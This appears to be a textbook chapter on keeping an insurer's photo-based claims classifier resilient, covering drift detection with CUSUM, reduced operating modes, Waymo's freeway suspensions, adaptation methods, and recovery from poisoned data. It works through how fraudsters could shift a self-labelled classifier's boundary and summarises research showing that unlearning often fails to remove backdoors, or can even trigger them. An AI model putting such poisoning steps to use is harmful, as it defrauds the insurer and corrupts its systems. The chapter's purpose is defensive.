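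Only the true outcome shows whether a decision was right, and it arrives late. If repair invoices take 30 days to arrive and a test needs five days of them, the test detects a change five weeks after it happens. Many claims that the agent pays automatically never produce an invoice, so the insurer should send a random sample of them to reviewers.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend setting alarm thresholds in advance and logging inputs, outputs, errors, alerts and updates. Later repairs are much easier if the logs also record which photos were used to train each version of the classifier.

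### A drift test

Suppose the classifier normally scores about 200 of 1,000 daily photos as severe. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 12.65. After the phone update, the average falls by about one standard deviation, to about 187, a count that would be unremarkable on any single day.

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become conspicuous. Each day it calculates

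$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{200 - n_t}{12.65} - 0.5\right)$$

where *n* is the number of photos scored as severe on day *t*. Subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum back towards zero in normal times. The insurer investigates when the sum exceeds a threshold, here 4.

| Day after the update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos scored as severe | 190 | 181 | 194 | 178 | 188 | 183 | 192 | 179 |
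| Running sum | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes on day 8. By then, the classifier has already scored about 100 severe photos as minor. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The averages below assume that daily variation is independent and normally distributed.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after this drop |
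|---|---|---|
| Running sum above 3 | 120 days | 6 days |
| Running sum above 4 | 340 days | 8 days |
| Running sum above 5 | 930 days | 10 days |
| A single day below 162 | 740 days | 44 days |

Raising the CUSUM threshold by 1 adds about two days of delay and cuts the false alarm rate by almost two thirds. The last rule raises an alarm only when a single day is three standard deviations below normal, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting change. An insurer that monitors 20 unrelated quantities with a threshold of 4 should expect a false alarm about every 17 days. Real claims also vary by weekday and season, and the insurer has to remove those patterns first or they will keep triggering false alarms.

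### Controlled degradation

An alarm justifies caution before anyone knows the cause, so the insurer can switch to one of the reduced modes it has prepared. If the cause is unknown, Moskalenko and colleagues recommend a "neutral" state that prevents further damage until someone diagnoses the problem.

Suppose 200 of the day's claims come with photos from the updated phone. The reviewers can take only 50 more claims a day, so sending them all 200 would create a backlog. The insurer can instead lower the agent's limit for these claims from 500 to 100 euros. If 150 of the 200 are for less than 100 euros, only 50 more go to review.

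As a simpler rule, the insurer could ignore the photo and pay only customers who have made no other claim that year. This avoids the classifier's fault but lets each dishonest customer succeed once a year. The insurer could also limit when it uses the classifier, for instance by rejecting photos from the updated phone and sending those customers to a workshop.

It should decide in advance when to return to normal. One possible rule is that the repaired classifier must pass its original tests and the running sum must stay below 1 for two weeks. If the system returned to normal as soon as the sum fell below 4, it might switch back and forth every few days.

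### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

In November 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo suspended its freeway rides but kept the rest of its service running. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway on 5 November, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred its driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It kept serving city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

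Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year, after similar incidents in May, and brought them back gradually from late July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo with the US road safety regulator, attributes the earlier failures to software that sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards and sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. The November incidents happened despite the corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The state will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

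Waymo limited its exposure both times by withdrawing its cars from freeways, but the first time it returned before the fault was fixed. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Investigators want to know whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

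When operators narrow the conditions in which a system can run, the new limits also have to exclude the dangerous cases. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on all vehicles affected by another recall while it developed a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. It still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

### Three ways to adapt

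Once the insurer has traced the errors to the phone update, it can retrain the classifier from scratch on old and new photos together. It can also use continual learning, which updates the existing classifier with new labelled photos as they arrive. A third option is run-time adaptation, in which the classifier adjusts to incoming photos as it processes them, without needing labels.

| Method | Speed | Forgetting | Exposure to attack |
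|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Slowest, since it needs labels and a full training run | Low if the old photos stay in the training set | People can check the data and test the model before release |
| Continual learning | Faster, since each update is small | High unless the method protects old knowledge | Many updates, each with less time for checks |
| Run-time adaptation | Can take effect within a batch of photos | Depends on how much it may change and whether it resets | Incoming photos affect the system at once |

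Forgetting happens because the new photos may need different parameter values from the old ones. Suppose one parameter *a* works best at 1 for ordinary photos and at 2 for smoothed ones. Training only on smoothed photos moves it to 2. Some continual learning methods add a penalty for leaving the old value:

$$\min_a\; (a-2)^2 + \lambda(a-1)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{2+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

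With a penalty weight λ of 0.25, the result is 1.8, which suits the new photos but loses much of the accuracy on the old ones. With λ = 4, it is 1.2, so the classifier stays accurate on the old photos but hardly adapts to the new ones. A large network can sometimes avoid this trade-off by using different parameters for the two kinds of photo. Mixing old photos into each update also helps. Even so, Moskalenko and colleagues consider it difficult for a large system to adapt quickly without severe forgetting.

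Run-time adaptation works best for simple changes. If an update brightens every photo by 20 steps, the system can cancel the effect by subtracting the average brightness of the latest 100 photos. But this correction lets each customer's photo affect how the system processes everyone else's. Suppose honest photos have an average brightness of 120, and an attacker supplies 20 of the 100 photos, all pure white (255). The average rises to 147, so the system makes the honest photos 27 steps darker than it should before classifying them.

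### Attacks that imitate drift

Reviewers take time to label photos, so an insurer might train on the classifier's own answers instead. If the classifier scored a photo as minor and nobody objected to the payment, the photo would count as an example of minor damage. This would remove one of the insurer's main protections against poisoning, which is that claimants can't choose the labels.

The simple dent classifier from the section on poisoning has a boundary of 5 cm, halfway between the averages for minor dents (2 cm) and severe ones (8 cm). A group of fraudsters submits as many photos as the honest customers with minor damage, all showing dents of 4.9 cm. The classifier labels them minor, so the average for minor dents rises to 3.45 cm and the boundary moves to about 5.7 cm. The fraudsters then submit dents of 5.6 cm, which are really severe. The classifier labels these minor too, and the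 boundary moves to 5.9 cm, assuming the average for severe dents stays at 8 cm.

A drift detector may not be able to distinguish this from a new kind of car with larger but harmless dents. The insurer can look for other signs, such as many new photos from linked accounts or repair shops, but a careful group will spread its claims across accounts and shops.

Waiting for confirmed outcomes stops most of this attack, because a workshop would label the 5.6 cm dents severe. It doesn't stop the first step, where the 4.9 cm dents really are minor and the boundary moves because the fraudsters have made such dents far too common in the data. The insurer therefore also has to limit how many training photos come from one group of customers.

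If the phone update causes 13 wrong scores a day, waiting 30 days to fix the fault results in about 390. If a hasty update would fix it at once but might let in poisoned data that causes 10,000 wrong scores before anyone notices, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of poisoning exceeds 3.9%. The insurer can reduce the harm from waiting by keeping the affected claims under a lower payment limit in the meantime, or by having assessors inspect a few dozen cars in person. A confirmed training set also leaves out customers who take the money and never repair the car, and their claims may differ from the rest.

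### Recovering from poisoned data

Suppose the insurer retrained in haste and an investigator later finds false photos from several linked accounts in the training data. The quickest repair is to return to an earlier version of the classifier. This completely removes the effects of the poisoning if the backup is older than the first poisoned photo. It also brings back the original fault with the updated phone, so the insurer has to restore the reduced payment limit. If the false photos stay in the data store, the next training run will produce the same behaviour again.

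Retraining without the suspect photos keeps what the classifier learned from clean ones, but it works only if the insurer has found nearly all the poisoned ones. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which attackers manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining failed to remove the effects even when the researchers had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. In a set of 50,000 photos, that would leave 100 of the 500 manipulated photos undetected. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

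Better detection makes retraining more promising. *SCR* (2026) compares each training example with trusted clean examples and looks for groups that deviate in the same direction. Across twelve kinds of backdoor attack on three image collections, it caught more than 99.5% of poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. At those rates, the insurer would miss two or three of its 500 poisoned photos and discard up to 990 clean ones.

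Classifiers retrained on the filtered data had an average clean accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of the ideal case, although accuracy on some categories still dropped. *SCR* assumes that all poisoned examples push the model towards the same category. This assumption fits a fraudster who always wants "minor", but the insurer would also need reference photos it can trust, such as ones taken by its own assessors.

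### Does unlearning remove poison?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without fully retraining it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which was trained to judge film reviews.

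One attack aimed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The results below are for 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000.

| Repair | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a student model to depart from its teacher on the poison | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
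| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent and two other methods | 10.0% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the poisoned examples. In this comparison, it left the classifier no better than random guessing, and five of the seven methods produced a less accurate classifier than leaving the poison in place.

Further training on clean images restored most of the lost accuracy but usually failed against an attack that made the classifier misjudge particular images. An insurer that checked only overall accuracy afterwards could conclude that the repair had worked even though the classifier still scored one fraudster's car as minor.

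Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a more sensitive check. They added faint random noise to some training examples and later tested whether the model's gradients on the clean originals still correlated with that noise. For a model not trained on the noise, the correlation averages zero. Most of the methods did well on the standard check, which uses the model's loss to infer whether an example was in the training data, but none erased the trace of the noise completely. This is evidence that removal was incomplete, but because random noise does no harm by itself, it isn't evidence that an attack survived.

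The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples change the parameters more than the same number of clean examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the computing budget allows. They also tend to change the parameters in directions that clean examples do not affect. Suppose a raw score is *a* times the depth of the dent plus *b* times the visibility of a sticker. The gradient for *b* is proportional to the sticker's visibility, which is zero in every clean photo, so training on clean photos leaves the attacker's value of *b* unchanged. Pawelczyk and colleagues found support for both explanations, but only in linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than the networks they had tried to repair.

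Some methods do work against some attacks. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most important to the poisoned examples, removed the BadNet backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined this method for cases where part of the poison is unknown, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Pawelczyk and colleagues included Selective Synaptic Dampening among the eight methods they tested, but got different results. This may be because BadNet relies on a visible patch, whereas their targeted image attack spread subtle changes over many training images.

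Work from 2026 has not overturned the negative finding. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) cites these experiments as a good test because they measure whether the planted behaviour is gone, not just whether the model avoids repeating certain text. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes newer techniques that avoid some of the collapses caused by gradient ascent, but it still uses full retraining as the gold standard.

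Unlearning can complete an attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until the developer removes certain clean data, so deleting a customer's photos at their request could activate it.

The insurer can afford to fully retrain a classifier trained on 50,000 photos, so it has little reason to risk using unlearning instead. Retraining a language model would cost far too much, and the insurer does not have the training data. The insurer would have to switch to another model and rely on the coded payment checks while the supplier investigates.

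### Defences that work against each other

Making a system more robust to one disturbance can make it more vulnerable to another. Moskalenko and colleagues cite cases in which adversarial training made a network less tolerant of hardware faults, and domain adaptation (fitting a model to a new kind of data) made it less resistant to attack.

The linear classifier is one example of how the first conflict could arise. Suppose one version reaches a raw score of 3 by adding 300 weak features that contribute 0.01 each, and a hardened version reaches the same score with three strong features that contribute 1 each. The hardened version is more difficult to attack with small changes, but a fault that sets one weight to zero removes a third of its score, compared with 1/300 of the other version's score.

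The second conflict could come from the training loss. If the insurer uses ordinary training to adapt a hardened classifier to smoothed photos, the loss again rewards relying on weak features that an attacker can reverse. The adapted classifier may then classify the new phone's photos accurately but fail the attack test that the old version passed.

Separate parts of the system can also conflict. A poison filter that discards photos unlike the older ones would throw out the smoothed photos that retraining needs. Waiting longer for confirmed outcomes keeps out false labels but leaves the classifier out of date for longer.

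Moskalenko and colleagues describe a way to choose between such designs, which is to maximise

$$\eta J + (1-\eta)R$$

where *J* is performance in normal conditions, *R* is the integral resilience index and η sets their relative weight. If one design has *J* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.85 and another has 0.93 and 0.91, the second wins with η = 0.5, by 0.92 to 0.90. With η = 0.9, the first wins by 0.940 to 0.928. Because *R* is usually an average over several disturbances, the insurer should also set a minimum for each one.

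### When to repeat the tests

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for a new assessment at regular intervals and whenever the data, users, attacks, models or deployment conditions change. For the claims system, that could mean the following:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or a new threshold | Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, and results for night photos and other small groups |
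| A new language model from the supplier | Prompt injection, retrieval, stated confidence and recovery from failed tools |
| A new document source or tool | Which text can influence a payment, and whether the coded checks cover every route to one |
| New hardware or number format | Stored reference photos, fault tests and any certificates |
| New phones, regions or repair rules | Calibration, the drift baseline and a fresh sample of true outcomes |
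| A newly published attack | An adaptive version of it against the current defences |
| A new or changed defence | All the tests above that it could affect, not only the one it is meant to improve |
| The end of an incident | The original failure and close variants of it, before normal limits return |

A supplier can change a rented model without telling the insurer, so testing the model every night on a fixed set of claims is useful here too. If many answers change at once, the insurer should treat the model as new.

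Frequent updates also make long records harder to interpret. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software and vehicles keep changing, so today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Similarly, if an insurer retrains its classifier six times in a year, an error rate averaged over that year may not reflect how the current version performs.
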